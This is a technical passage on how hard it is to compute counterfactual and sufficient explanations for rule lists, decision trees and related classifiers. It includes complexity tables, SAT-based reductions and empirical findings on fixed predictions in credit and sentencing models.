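Adding more extra features lets us rule out a guaranteed factor of d^(1−ε) for any fast method, where d is the total number of features. A flip changes at most d features, so any known flip is already within a factor of d of the smallest. In the worst case, a fast method can therefore guarantee little improvement on a flip the applicant already has.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys complexity results for many types of model. Its table lists fast methods for finding a smallest change that flips a prediction for decision trees and for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0. It is also hard for all the ensembles (models that combine several others) in the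 table.

Limits on which inputs are acceptable can make an easy problem hard. Finding a closest input that changes a perceptron's prediction becomes NP-complete if the input must also pass a plausibility test that uses a neural network. The table of counterfactual results has no row for rule lists, despite Audemard and colleagues' 2021 result. Rule lists appear only in a second table, which lists finding a smallest sufficient set of features as NP-hard for them.

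The survey mentions one earlier approximation result, by Weng and colleagues (2018). It establishes a logarithmic barrier like the one above for ReLU networks, with the number of neurons in place of the number of rules.

Artelt and colleagues add three theorems of their own, covering ReLU networks with one hidden layer, models that average the outputs of decision trees, and k-nearest-neighbour models, which average the values of the most similar stored cases. The inputs are yes/no features and the outputs are numbers. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs and a penalty for the changes. This penalty may grow no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the smallest possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial.

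That factor is exponential mainly because of the penalty for missing the desired output, not the number of changes. The proofs translate a 3-SAT formula into a model that outputs 0 for satisfying assignments and at least M, a huge number, for all other inputs. If the desired output is 0, the penalty for missing it is at least M². A method that stays within the factor must therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever there is one.

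The argument also works for a rule list that predicts numbers, although the theorems do not cover rule lists. Each clause rule would output M, and the default rule would output 0.

### Changes that a person can make

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better prediction through changes they can make. The limits on these changes are often more complicated than a list of features that may change. For example, age can only increase, and someone who keeps an account open for two more years also gets two years older.

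Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call a prediction fixed if no feasible change leads to the desired outcome. They illustrate this with an invented loan dataset with two features: whether the person has applied before, and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but not back. The most accurate classifier refuses people for whom both are yes and approves everyone else, so it amounts to a rule list with one rule before the default. A refusal would flip only if one of the features changed back to no, so all 42 people refused have fixed predictions.

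To detect fixed predictions, Kothari and colleagues compute every input a person can reach and run the model on each. A single approval proves that recourse exists, but proving that none exists requires the complete set of reachable inputs, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. They keep the set manageable by handling unrelated features separately. Forbidding changes to one feature is among the simplest constraints in this framework, so the proof with y applies, and checking for recourse in rule lists is hard in the worst case.

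They tested models on three credit datasets, using only constraints that nobody could dispute, such as physical limits. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused people whose predictions could not be changed.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
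| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures show that fixed predictions are common in credit models, and that how common they are depends on the model as well as the data. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally accurate, but the random forest left more people without recourse. The true shares of people without recourse are probably higher, because individuals face further constraints of their own. None of these models is a rule list, so the figures do not measure how often rule lists produce fixed predictions.

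Software that searches for flips without handling all the constraints can propose impossible changes and miss possible ones. For the XGBoost model on the FICO data, the tool DiCE proposed changes for 57.3% of refused people, but for 42.1% of refused people the changes were impossible. It found no changes for another 21.1%, who did have recourse. In a separate test of the logistic regression model, a method that enforced only simple constraints appeared to find recourse for about 99% of people, although 22.2% had none.

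Explanations that lenders already give can have a similar fault. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and companies often choose these by scoring how much each feature contributed. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) show in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that this method can highlight features that a person cannot change, or whose change would not help. They propose scoring each feature by the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval.

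If every feature scores zero, either the prediction cannot be changed or the person has to change several features together. The loan applicant at 0000 gets four zeros with rules R1 to R7, where changing two features is enough, and also with R1 to R10, where no combination of changes works.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated credit assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, and that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

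In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) test a random sample of feasible changes when a model has too many reachable inputs to list. They trained models on the records of 29,400 defendants from New York State to predict rearrest within three years of release. The test let defendants clear their criminal history and join more programmes, but not change their age or other demographic features. Of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% had predictions that the test classed as fixed. The main causes were age at release and drug abuse, two features that the test treated as unchangeable.

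Here, "fixed" means only that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would alter the prediction, according to the test at the 5% significance level. Reaching that conclusion takes at least 299 samples. Flips can be much rarer than that. With rules R1 to R9, one input in sixteen leads to "grant", but a similar list with forty features could have one such input in about a trillion. A sample would almost certainly miss it, so sampling cannot replace a proof that no flip exists.

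*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) provides such proofs for linear classifiers, which include systems that add up points. Its method finds groups of possible people whose predictions are fixed. Checking only the people in the training data can miss members of these groups. On the FICO data, that check wrongly cleared 37.4% of the groups examined.

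They applied the method to a sentencing risk score from Pennsylvania, which adds up points for 37 features and classes a person as low-risk below 5 points. Even when every feature except age and gender could change, two groups could never be classed as low-risk. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues report that the score predicts reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history. The score was simple enough for experts to scrutinise, and outside auditors had checked it periodically, but none of them had noticed this.

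## How rule length, feature type and list length set the difficulty

Deciding whether a prediction can be changed is NP-complete for rule lists in general, but easy for many kinds of list. The difficulty depends largely on how many conditions each rule has and what kind of feature the rules test. The table covers lists with any number of rules. "Fast" means that some method is fast on every list of that kind.

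| Conditions per rule | Features | Does any flip exist? | Is there a flip with at most k changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any | Fast | Fast |
| At most two | Yes/no | Fast | NP-complete |
| At most two | Numbers compared with thresholds | Fast | NP-complete |
| At most two | Three values, tested for equality | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most three | Yes/no | NP-complete | NP-complete |

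The answers in the third column stay the same when only some features may change.

### One condition per rule

An input can break a rule with a single condition on a yes/no feature in only one way. To reach a rule, an input must break every earlier one, so the earlier rules fix the values of all the features they test. We can therefore go down the list, recording these forced values. At each rule with a different prediction, we add the rule's own condition and count how many forced values differ from the starting input. If two forced values conflict, no input can reach and satisfy that rule. The lowest count is the size of the smallest change.

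The problem is no harder when features have more than two values. Each earlier rule then excludes some values of one feature, and that feature has to change only if its starting value is excluded.

Angelino and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used their program CORELS to learn a list of this kind from records of police stops in New York. It predicts whether an officer who frisks or searches someone will find a weapon:

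- IF stop reason = suspicious object THEN yes
- IF location = transit authority THEN yes
- IF location = housing authority THEN no
- IF city = Manhattan THEN yes
- OTHERWISE no

Suppose police stop someone on transit property in Manhattan because of a suspicious object. The smallest change alters two features, the stop reason and the location, and reaches the third rule. Reaching the default rule also requires changing the city.

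### Two conditions on yes/no features

Breaking a rule with two conditions means satisfying a clause with two literals. Reaching a target rule is therefore a 2-SAT problem, where each clause has at most two literals. *The random K-satisfiability problem* notes that 2-SAT is in P. A list has no more targets than rules, so we can solve one 2-SAT problem per target and find out in polynomial time whether a flip exists.

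The following list shows why 2-SAT is easy. The applicant starts with 0 on all five features.

- C1: IF a=0, b=0 THEN refuse
- C2: IF b=0, c=0 THEN refuse
- C3: IF c=0, d=0 THEN refuse
- C4: IF d=0, e=0 THEN refuse
- C5: IF e=0, a=0 THEN refuse
- Default rule: OTHERWISE grant

If a=0, breaking C1 requires b=1 and breaking C5 requires e=1. These values also break C2 and C4. That leaves C3, which tests only c and d. Choosing c=0 forces d=1, which gives 01011 and the prediction "grant".

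In general, choosing one value forces a chain of others. If the chain leads to a contradiction, we try the opposite value, and if that fails too, no input reaches the target. If the chain ends without a contradiction, every rule that tests a feature we set is broken, and we never have to reconsider the choice.

Finding the smallest change is harder. The input 01011 changes three features, and two would not be enough, because each feature occurs in only two of the five rules. This counting argument works because the list is so regular. The general problem is vertex cover, which is to decide, for a set of points with some joined by lines, whether some k points include at least one end of every line. Each point becomes a feature and each line becomes a rule. In the list above, the lines form a five-sided ring. Vertex cover is the hitting set problem with two elements in each set, and Karp's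 1972 paper proved it NP-complete too.

A fast method can flip the prediction with at most twice as many changes as necessary. Whenever a rule still applies, the method changes both of that rule's features. The bound holds because no two of these rules share a feature, and any set of changes that flips the prediction must include at least one feature from each of them. On the ring, the method might change a and b, then c and d, for a total of four. In 1992, Dan Gusfield and Leonard Pitt gave a method that achieves the same factor of two for 2-SAT in general, and so for every list with two-condition rules on yes/no features. For rule lists without a limit on rule length, no fast method can guarantee a comparable bound unless P = NP.

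Only the rules that give the current prediction need to be short, since a flip does not have to avoid any others.

### A third condition

With three conditions per rule, one choice may no longer force the next. If a choice makes one literal of a two-literal clause false, the other must be true, but in a three-literal clause either of the remaining two could be true, so the method has to guess. The translation from 3-SAT shows that no polynomial-time method can solve the problem for every list unless P = NP.

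Ordyniak and colleagues prove hardness for three-condition rules by starting from a hard problem, which is to decide whether a formula is true under every assignment when it consists of groups of at most three literals, joined by AND within each group and by OR between groups. They first check the assignment that makes every variable false. If the formula is false there, the answer is "no". Otherwise, they turn each group into a rule that predicts 1 and add a default rule that predicts 0, so the list is constant exactly when the formula is always true. Their summary table lists finding explanations as hard for some constant rule length, and the proof shows that this constant can be three. With two conditions per rule on yes/no features, constant lists are easy to recognise by the 2-SAT argument.

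A few long rules among many short ones add little difficulty. If a list has t rules with three conditions and the rest have at most two, we can try every way of choosing one condition to break in each long rule. Each choice leaves a 2-SAT problem, so there are at most 3^t of these problems for each target. Five long rules give up to 243 problems, but fifty give up to about 7 × 10²³.

### Three values instead of two

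Two conditions per rule are already enough for hardness if features can take three values. Take a map, and give each country a feature with the values red, green and blue. For every pair of neighbouring countries, write three rules:

- IF the first country = red, the second country = red THEN refuse
- IF the first country = green, the second country = green THEN refuse
- IF the first country = blue, the second country = blue THEN refuse

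The default rule predicts "grant", and every country starts red. An input reaches the default rule exactly when no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Deciding whether three colours are enough for a map is NP-complete, so deciding whether a flip exists is NP-complete for these lists.

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another. Their six borders give 18 rules over four features, and no flip exists, because four countries that all touch need four colours and only three are available. Without the three rules for the border between Belgium and Germany, two changes would flip the prediction. France could turn green and Luxembourg blue, while Belgium and Germany both stayed red.

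The chains fail here because ruling out red for a country still leaves two colours. Replacing each country's feature with three yes/no features, one per colour, does not help. Every rule would still have two conditions, but each country must have some colour, which adds the three-literal clause "red OR green OR blue". Without that clause the problem would be easy, but the answer would be useless. With all the colour features set to 0, no rule would apply, so the prediction would flip even though no country had a colour.

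The same mistake is possible with real data. CORELS needs yes/no features, so Angelino and colleagues split age into five groups, each with its own yes/no feature. A program that treated those features as independent could suggest a change that leaves someone in no age group.

Numeric features behave differently if each condition compares a number with a threshold. Consider the rule

> IF income ≤ 30, debt > 10 THEN refuse.

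The rule "income ≤ 30 AND debt > 10" does not apply to an applicant if income > 30 OR debt ≤ 10. Each threshold test, such as "income > 30", becomes a yes/no variable. If another rule tests whether income is above 20, then "income > 20" must be true whenever "income > 30" is. The two-literal clause (NOT income > 30 OR income > 20) enforces this. Linking each threshold to the next rules out every inconsistent combination, so the whole problem stays within 2-SAT however many values the feature has.

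An equality test on a number usually takes two thresholds. "Age = 21–22", for example, means that age is above 20 and at most 22. A rule that tests for this age group and for two or three previous offences therefore needs four thresholds, although it is written as two conditions.

### Keeping some quantities small

The results so far limit the length of rules but not the number of rules or changes. Parameterized complexity studies how hard a problem is when one such quantity, called the parameter, stays small while the rest of the problem grows. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if an algorithm solves it in at most f(k)·n^c steps, where k is the parameter, n is the length of the problem's description and c is a constant. The function f may grow very fast, but c is the same for every k.

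A weaker property, called XP, allows the exponent to grow with k. Finding a smallest change is in XP when the parameter is the number of changes, because we can try every set of at most k features. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that this works for any model whose predictions are quick to compute. But it soon becomes slow, since with 300 features and at most five changes there are already about 20 billion sets to try.

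The search algorithm, which breaks one rule at a time, is much faster when rules are short. If no rule has more than a conditions and at most k changes are allowed, it takes on the order of a^k·‖L‖² steps, where ‖L‖ is the number of conditions plus the number of rules. With three conditions per rule and five changes, it tries at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences for each target. The number of features affects the running time only through the length of the list.

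The next table shows how the results for a single rule list depend on which quantities stay small. The last column covers finding a sufficient explanation with the fewest features.

| What stays small | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | FPT | FPT |
| Rule length | NP-hard from two conditions | NP-hard from two conditions |
| Size of the answer | XP, but W[2]-hard | Hard even for size 0 |
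| Rule length and size of the answer | FPT | Hard even for three conditions and size 0 |

W[2]-hardness is evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), because if it were, every problem in the class W[2] would be too, which most researchers doubt. The hardness proof uses the hitting set problem, with the size of the hitting set as the parameter. In the rule lists it constructs, a rule can have as many conditions as there are features, so a search that breaks one rule at a time may face hundreds of choices at each step.

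Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is also hard, because vertex cover reduces to it. Suppose each line of the graph becomes a rule that predicts "grant" when both its ends are 1, the default rule predicts "refuse", and every feature starts at 0. Keeping a set of features at 0 guarantees refusal exactly when the set includes at least one end of every line.

The two columns differ in the last two rows because a guarantee involves every input. A sufficient explanation of size 0 exists exactly when the list is constant, and deciding that is already hard with three-condition rules. A search can reach a flip in a few steps if the flip changes only a few features. "Why not?" is therefore easier in this respect than "why?" for someone who could change only a few things.

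To analyze how the number of rules affects difficulty, Ordyniak and colleagues translate the list into a circuit and apply a general theorem about circuits with a simple structure. Their measure of this structure can be as large as 3·2^(3ℓ) for a list with ℓ rules, or 98,304 for five rules, so the theorem does not give a practical method.

The number of features hardly matters when there are few rules. Suppose four rules come before the target. In each of them, a yes/no feature is absent, occurs with its starting value, or occurs with the opposite value, so there are at most 3⁴ = 81 kinds of feature. Two features of the same kind that the target doesn't test are interchangeable, and changing both has the same effect as changing one. A list with a million features therefore reduces to one with at most 81, plus those in the target.

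### Short lists

When the list and its rules are short, an even simpler method is to try every combination of conditions to break. In a list of five rules with two conditions each, an input reaches the fifth rule only if it breaks at least one condition in each of the four before it. Choosing one condition from each of those four gives at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each one, we check whether the choices conflict with each other or with the fifth rule's conditions, and count the changes they require. The combination that needs the fewest changes without a conflict gives the smallest change that makes the input reach the fifth rule. This method also works with three-valued features, even though they make the problem hard for long lists.

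With m earlier rules of a conditions each, there are up to a^m combinations. With n yes/no features, there are only 2^n inputs, so we can check either the combinations or the inputs, whichever are fewer. The seven-rule loan list has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations but only sixteen inputs, so the table of inputs was the better choice. Both methods are impractical only if a list has many rules and many features.

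The problem can become hard again for short lists when several of them vote. Ordyniak and colleagues show that deciding whether any change flips the majority's prediction is NP-hard even if each list has just one rule before its default and that rule has at most two conditions. The proof uses a version of the problem of finding a group of mutual friends. Each feature records whether a person is in the group. For each pair of people who are not friends, several identical lists vote against any group that includes both. One more list per person votes for any group that includes that person. Other lists always vote "no", and there are enough of them that only a large enough group of friends wins a majority. If the number of lists is fixed, finding a smallest change remains FPT in rule length and number of changes together.

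### Random lists

All the hardness results concern the worst case. To see how hard typical problems are, researchers have generated many random 3-SAT formulas, usually by picking three different variables at random for each clause and negating each variable with probability one half. Such a formula translates into a random rule list in which every rule before the default has three conditions and predicts "refuse".

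With few clauses per variable, almost all formulas are satisfiable and a solution is easy to find, while with many, almost none are satisfiable and a solver runs into contradictions early. The hard formulas lie between, where about half are satisfiable. For large formulas, this ratio is about 4.27 clauses per variable; *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) gives 4.262. As the ratio approaches this value, the solutions split into a huge number of small, separate clusters, which then disappear.

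For 20 features, a ratio of 4.27 gives about 85 rules, but the point where half the formulas are satisfiable is a little higher for small formulas. In *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) tested 10,000 formulas at each of many sizes and put this point at about 91 clauses for 20 variables, or 4.55 per variable. With 88 clauses, 60% of their formulas were still satisfiable. UBC's *Uniform Random-3-SAT*, a standard collection of test problems, also uses 91 clauses for its 20-variable formulas.

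A rule list of this size would fill a couple of pages. Each rule applies to one input in eight, so on average a fraction (7/8)⁹¹ of the 1,048,576 inputs match none of the 91 rules, which is between five and six inputs per list. About half of the lists have no such inputs, and the rest have about ten each.

Such lists are easy for a computer. Crawford and Auton counted how often their solver had to try both values of a variable. Near the halfway point, this happened about once per formula with 20 variables, 36 times with 100, 1,268 times with 200 and 44,646 times with 300. The count doubled with roughly every 20 additional variables. At ten clauses per variable, the count also grew exponentially, but doubled only with about every 68 additional variables.

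Formulas with few clauses were very easy. Crawford and Auton generated a million formulas with 200 variables at each of several ratios of clauses to variables between 1.8 and 3. Even the hardest was many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the halfway point. Ian Gent and Toby Walsh had earlier found rare formulas in the easy region that were harder than any near the halfway point. Crawford and Auton think this was probably because Gent and Walsh's solver chose variables in a fixed order, not because of the formulas themselves.

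A sharp change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable does not by itself make a problem hard. Large random 2-SAT formulas make this change at one clause per variable, yet 2-SAT is always easy. Similarly, random lists of two-condition rules on yes/no features go from nearly always having a flip to nearly never having one at about one rule per feature. On either side of that point, a fast method can tell whether a given list has a flip.

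Crawford and Auton warn against applying the ratio to formulas from other sources. For example, the loan list with all ten rules has only 2.5 rules per feature, well below 4.27, yet no flip exists because its rules were not chosen at random. Lists known to have a flip also differ from random ones. UBC reports that formulas made by picking a solution first and then keeping only random clauses that agree with it tend to be much easier for solvers that improve a guess step by step. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* describes other ways to build in a solution that keep the problem hard. In its tests with 1,000 variables and five clauses per variable, the difficulty depended on the mix of clause types.

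### The lists that learners produce

Some learning programs produce lists far smaller than this. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest total of training errors and a penalty for each rule, and proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better. Angelino and colleagues used it to predict which of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, would face a new charge within two years. They allowed at most two conditions per rule. A typical result was:

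- IF age = 18–20, sex = male THEN yes
- IF age = 21–22, previous offences = 2–3 THEN yes
- IF previous offences > 3 THEN yes
- OTHERWISE no

It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that requires answers to more than 130 questions. Lists of this kind were 66.5% accurate, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

There are only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 ways to break all three rules. To get the prediction "no", a man of 19 with five previous offences would need to have three or fewer offences and also a different age or sex. If his number of offences cannot go down, he can never get a "no", because the third rule applies to everyone with more than three offences whom the first two rules do not cover. This is easy to see from such a short list, even though it combines two-condition rules with many-valued features, which makes the problem NP-complete when lists may be long.

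The penalty for each rule, expressed as a share of the training cases, largely determines how long the lists are. The results below are for a data set of 29,595 police stops, with one condition per rule.

| Penalty per rule | Rules before the default | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1% | 3 | 70 seconds |
| 0.25% | 6 to 10 | 27 minutes |

The lists had only three or four rules because adding more did not improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty for each rule. The penalty alone would allow much longer lists. For the Broward County list, it was 0.5% per rule. Predicting "no" for everyone there would be wrong in 46% of cases, so the penalties in an optimal list cannot add up to more than 46%, which allows about 92 rules.

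Limits on computing time also keep such lists simple. In *Exploring the Rashomon set using rule lists*, van Keulen (2025) ran CORELS thousands of times on samples of five data sets to collect near-optimal lists. To finish each data set within 15 hours on an ordinary workstation, he allowed one condition per rule and at most 13 rules, and cut four of the data sets to 25 features. For every list found this way, one pass from top to bottom gives the smallest change. Learners that add rules greedily, such as CN2, do not have to prove that a list is optimal, and their lists can be much longer.

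## Models from which the answer can be read directly

The why-not question becomes easy once we write the loan rules as a decision tree. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. This tree makes the same predictions as rules R1 to R7:

- a=0: refuse
- a=1: test b
  - b=0: test d
    - d=0: refuse
    - d=1: grant
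  - b=1: test c
    - c=0: test d
      - d=0: grant
      - d=1: refuse
    - c=1: test d
      - d=0: refuse
      - d=1: grant

An input reaches a leaf exactly when it passes every test on the path to that leaf. The smallest change that takes an input to a given leaf therefore alters the features whose tests the input fails and no others. Three leaves predict "grant", and the table shows what two refused applicants would have to change to reach each of them.

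| Path to "grant" | Tests that 0000 fails | Tests that 0010 fails |
|---|---|---|
| a=1, b=0, d=1 | a, d | a, d |
| a=1, b=1, c=0, d=0 | a, b | a, b, c |
| a=1, b=1, c=1, d=1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, d |

The size of the smallest change is the lowest number of failed tests on any of these paths, which is two for both applicants. Removing the last set in each column, which contains {a, d}, leaves the same contrastive explanations as before.

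Only one path in a tree leads to each leaf, whereas in a rule list there are often several ways to make each earlier rule fail.

### Listing every contrastive explanation

The same procedure works for any tree. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, proved that each path to a different prediction gives at most one contrastive explanation. We can list them all in three steps:

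1. Go through every path that ends in a different prediction.
2. For each path, record the features whose tests the input fails.
3. Discard any set that contains another recorded set.

With m features and q such paths, the first two steps take about m·q operations, and comparing every pair of sets takes about m·q². If a path tests a numeric feature several times, that feature still counts as one change. If some features must keep their values, we skip every path that requires changing one of them.

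The method assumes that every leaf can be reached by at least one input. Huang and colleagues point out that published trees don't always meet this requirement. Some contain paths whose conditions contradict each other, and others have dead ends where an input gets no prediction.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, adapt the method to give one set of answers for everyone at the same leaf. Their version ignores any feature that the path to that leaf does not test. The only answer for the leaf at a=0 is then {a}. An applicant at 0001 gets the loan by changing a alone, but the applicant at 0000 must also change b or d.

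The path to a person's own leaf is a less reliable answer to "why?" because it can include superfluous features. At 1000, the path tests a, b and d, but b=0 and d=0 guarantee refusal whatever a is. A path can have many more superfluous features than this. Izza and colleagues consider trees that predict 1 when at least one of m features equals 1. Every such tree has a path that tests all m features, although the value of the last one alone guarantees the prediction. They also found superfluous features on 55% to 75% of the paths in trees from learners designed to produce optimal, sparse trees.

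### The cost of converting a list

We can turn any rule list into a tree, but the tree may be enormous. Suppose a lender grants a loan if both features in at least one of k separate pairs equal 1. A rule list needs only one two-condition rule for each pair, followed by a default rule that predicts "refuse".

An applicant with 1 on every feature loses the loan only if at least one feature in every pair changes. There are 2^k ways to choose exactly one feature from each pair, and each choice is a contrastive explanation, because undoing any of the changes restores a pair of ones. A tree gives at most one contrastive explanation per "refuse" leaf, so the tree must have at least 2^k of these leaves.

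For k=20, the list has 20 rules before the default, with 40 conditions, but every equivalent tree has at least 1,048,576 leaves. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree doesn't help here, because the tree is so much larger than the list. The why-not question was already easy to answer from the list, since the applicant whose features are all ones has to change 20 of them.

A binary decision diagram can avoid this growth. It works like a tree, except that several branches may lead to the same test. For the pairs, the diagram tests the two features of the first pair and moves on to the second pair as soon as it finds a 0. With k=20, it needs only 40 tests.

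The diagram still has more than a million paths, so listing them is impractical. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, find the smallest change without doing so. They work upwards from the leaves and give each test the lowest number of changes that leads from there to a different prediction:

- A leaf with a different prediction gets 0, and a leaf with the present prediction gets infinity.
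- A branch costs the number at its lower end, plus 1 if taking it requires changing the feature.
- Each test gets the cost of its cheaper branch.

The number at the top is the size of the smallest change. In the loan tree, for the applicant at 0000, the test of b gets 1, because changing either b or d is then enough to reach "grant". Reaching that test requires changing a, so the number at the top is 2.

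This method works only for free diagrams, in which no path tests the same feature twice. Any rule list can be turned into a diagram of about the same length by linking each failed condition to the start of the next rule, but this diagram is usually not free, because several rules test the same feature. On the loan list with all ten rules, no flip exists for the applicant at 0000, but the method would report that one change is enough. It would change a to 1 to break R1, then treat a as 0 again in all the later rules.

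If we could quickly convert every rule list into a free diagram, we could also answer the why-not question quickly, so no fast conversion method exists unless P = NP. Individual lists may still convert efficiently. Huang and colleagues learned rule lists from 11 data sets and compiled them into diagrams that are free because they test the features in a fixed order.

### Rules without an order

A tree is a special case of a rule set, an unordered collection of rules. Each path in the tree is a rule, and exactly one rule applies to each input. Reading off flips requires only that rules with different predictions never apply to the same input and that the rules cover every input without a default.

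Anyone who meets the conditions of a "grant" rule then gets the loan, regardless of the other rules. Conversely, everyone who gets the loan meets the conditions of at least one "grant" rule. The size of the smallest change is therefore the lowest number of conditions that the input fails in any rule with a different prediction.

The loan list takes this form if we replace its default rule with three explicit ones:

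- G1: IF a=1, b=0, d=1 THEN grant
- G2: IF a=1, c=1, d=1 THEN grant
- G3: IF a=1, b=1, c=0, d=0 THEN grant

The order of the rules no longer matters. G1 and G2 both apply to 1011, but they give the same prediction. The applicant at 0000 fails two conditions of G1, three of G2 and two of G3, so the smallest change again alters two features.

These rules are hard to find because a default rule covers whatever inputs the other rules leave over, without describing them. Replacing the default rule with explicit refusals would take at least 2^k rules for the k pairs of features, for the same reason that a tree needs that many leaves.

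Keeping the default rule makes the problem NP-complete again, even if no rules conflict. The clause rules in the translation from 3-SAT all predict "refuse", so they cannot contradict one another in any order. Deciding whether some input matches none of them is the original 3-SAT problem.

With independent features, checking for conflicts is easy because two rules can apply together unless they require different values of the same feature. Checking that a rule set covers every input is hard in general, but it is easy if no two rules overlap, because the rules then cover every input exactly when their shares of the inputs sum to 1. In the loan tree, the leaf at a=0 covers half the inputs, two leaves cover an eighth each, and four cover a sixteenth each, for a total of 1.

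### How often learned rules conflict

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, ask when a person can read the answer to a why question directly from a rule. Their results apply to rules that test features for exact values. If a rule applies and no rule with a different prediction can apply at the same time, its features guarantee the prediction.

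These features form a sufficient explanation if, in addition, the whole set is free of conflicts and the rule has no redundant conditions. A condition is redundant if dropping it would not change which inputs the rules for that prediction cover. It may follow from the rule's other conditions, or other rules may already cover the inputs that dropping it would add. (A default rule with the same prediction can also make a condition unnecessary.)

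Siala and colleagues tested rule sets from two learning programs, Orange and Boomer, and limited the analysis of each set to one hour. In the table, opposing rules are rules with different predictions. The last two columns give averages for the sets whose analysis finished in time.

| Program | Rule sets | Timed out | Rules per set | Opposing pairs that can apply together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 127 | 12 | 175 | 50% |
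| Boomer | 180 | 16 | 97 | 99% |

Boomer's figure is unsurprising because Boomer uses boosting, which combines many overlapping rules to make accurate predictions. Orange's figure is better evidence about rule sets that people might hope to read one rule at a time. Short rules conflict easily, since two rules that test different features can always apply to the same input. Redundant conditions were rare in the output of both programs, so conflicts were the main obstacle.

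Conflicts also appeared in the output of Anchors, a tool that explains individual predictions of any model with a rule. Across twelve combinations of data set and model, between 0.25% and 9.4% of opposing pairs conflicted.

These findings concern why questions. Rules R1 to R7 of the loan list never conflict, so whichever one applies gives features that guarantee refusal. But the applicant can't learn from any of them how to reach the default rule. Siala and colleagues leave rule lists out of their study because such lists are difficult to explain.

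### Keeping explanations short by design

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, ask which classifiers can provide the explanations that a person should get. They call a family of classifiers interpretable if, for some fixed k, every prediction has a sufficient explanation with at most k features.

This also means that the smallest change involves at most k features. Suppose one applicant was refused a loan and another got one. Some set of at most k of the second applicant's feature values guarantees the loan, so the first applicant can get it by copying those values. But short contrastive explanations do not imply short sufficient ones. If the prediction depends only on whether the number of ones is even, changing any single feature flips it, but guaranteeing it requires fixing every feature.

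For yes/no features and two predictions, a classifier meets this requirement exactly when rules with at most k conditions can describe all the inputs for each prediction. The rules for one prediction form a DNF formula, which joins the conditions in each rule with AND and the rules with OR. Cooper and colleagues prove that k^k rules are enough for each prediction, however many features there are. With k=3, that is at most 27 rules for "grant" and 27 for "refuse". The two groups never conflict and need no default rule, so a refused applicant can read from any "grant" rule which changes would reverse the decision.

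Decision trees of depth k meet the requirement, since no path has more than k tests. Rule lists do not always meet it. In the example with pairs of features, the applicant with all ones has to change k features, although each rule has only two conditions.

As an alternative to trees, Cooper and colleagues propose nested k-DNFs. These start from a table of conditions with k rows and k columns. Each rule takes conditions from the left end of one or more rows, up to k conditions in total. Suppose k=2 and the table is:

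| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a=1 | b=1 |
| Row 2 | c=1 | d=1 |

If each row becomes one rule, the two rules grant a loan when a=b=1 or c=d=1. A loan is refused when each row contains at least one zero, so four rules with two conditions each describe the refusals. A decision tree for the same classifier needs depth 4.

The table also keeps explanations of refusals short. To guarantee refusal, a set of features must break at least one condition in every "grant" rule. If the set has no unnecessary features, each condition it breaks must be the only broken condition in some rule. Two broken conditions from the same row can't both meet this requirement, because any rule that includes the one further right also includes the other. The set therefore breaks at most one condition per row, so at most k in total.

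In tests on 11 data sets, nested k-DNFs were about as accurate overall as trees of depth k, but the two differed considerably on some data sets. On the lymphography data with k=3, the best nested k-DNFs reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for trees. On tic-tac-toe positions with k=6, trees reached 92.3%, while nested k-DNFs reached at most 79.4%. Cooper and colleagues used a simple learning method and expect that a better one could improve the results.

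### Rule lists compared with other models

Barceló and colleagues compare models by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions, although it is disputed whether this measures interpretability. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to ensembles. The table combines these results with those for rule lists, all for models with yes/no features.

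| Model | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient explanation | Counting inputs with a given prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or free diagram | Fast | NP-complete | Fast |
| Perceptron | Fast | Fast | #P-complete |
| Rule list | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |
| Ensemble of trees or perceptrons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

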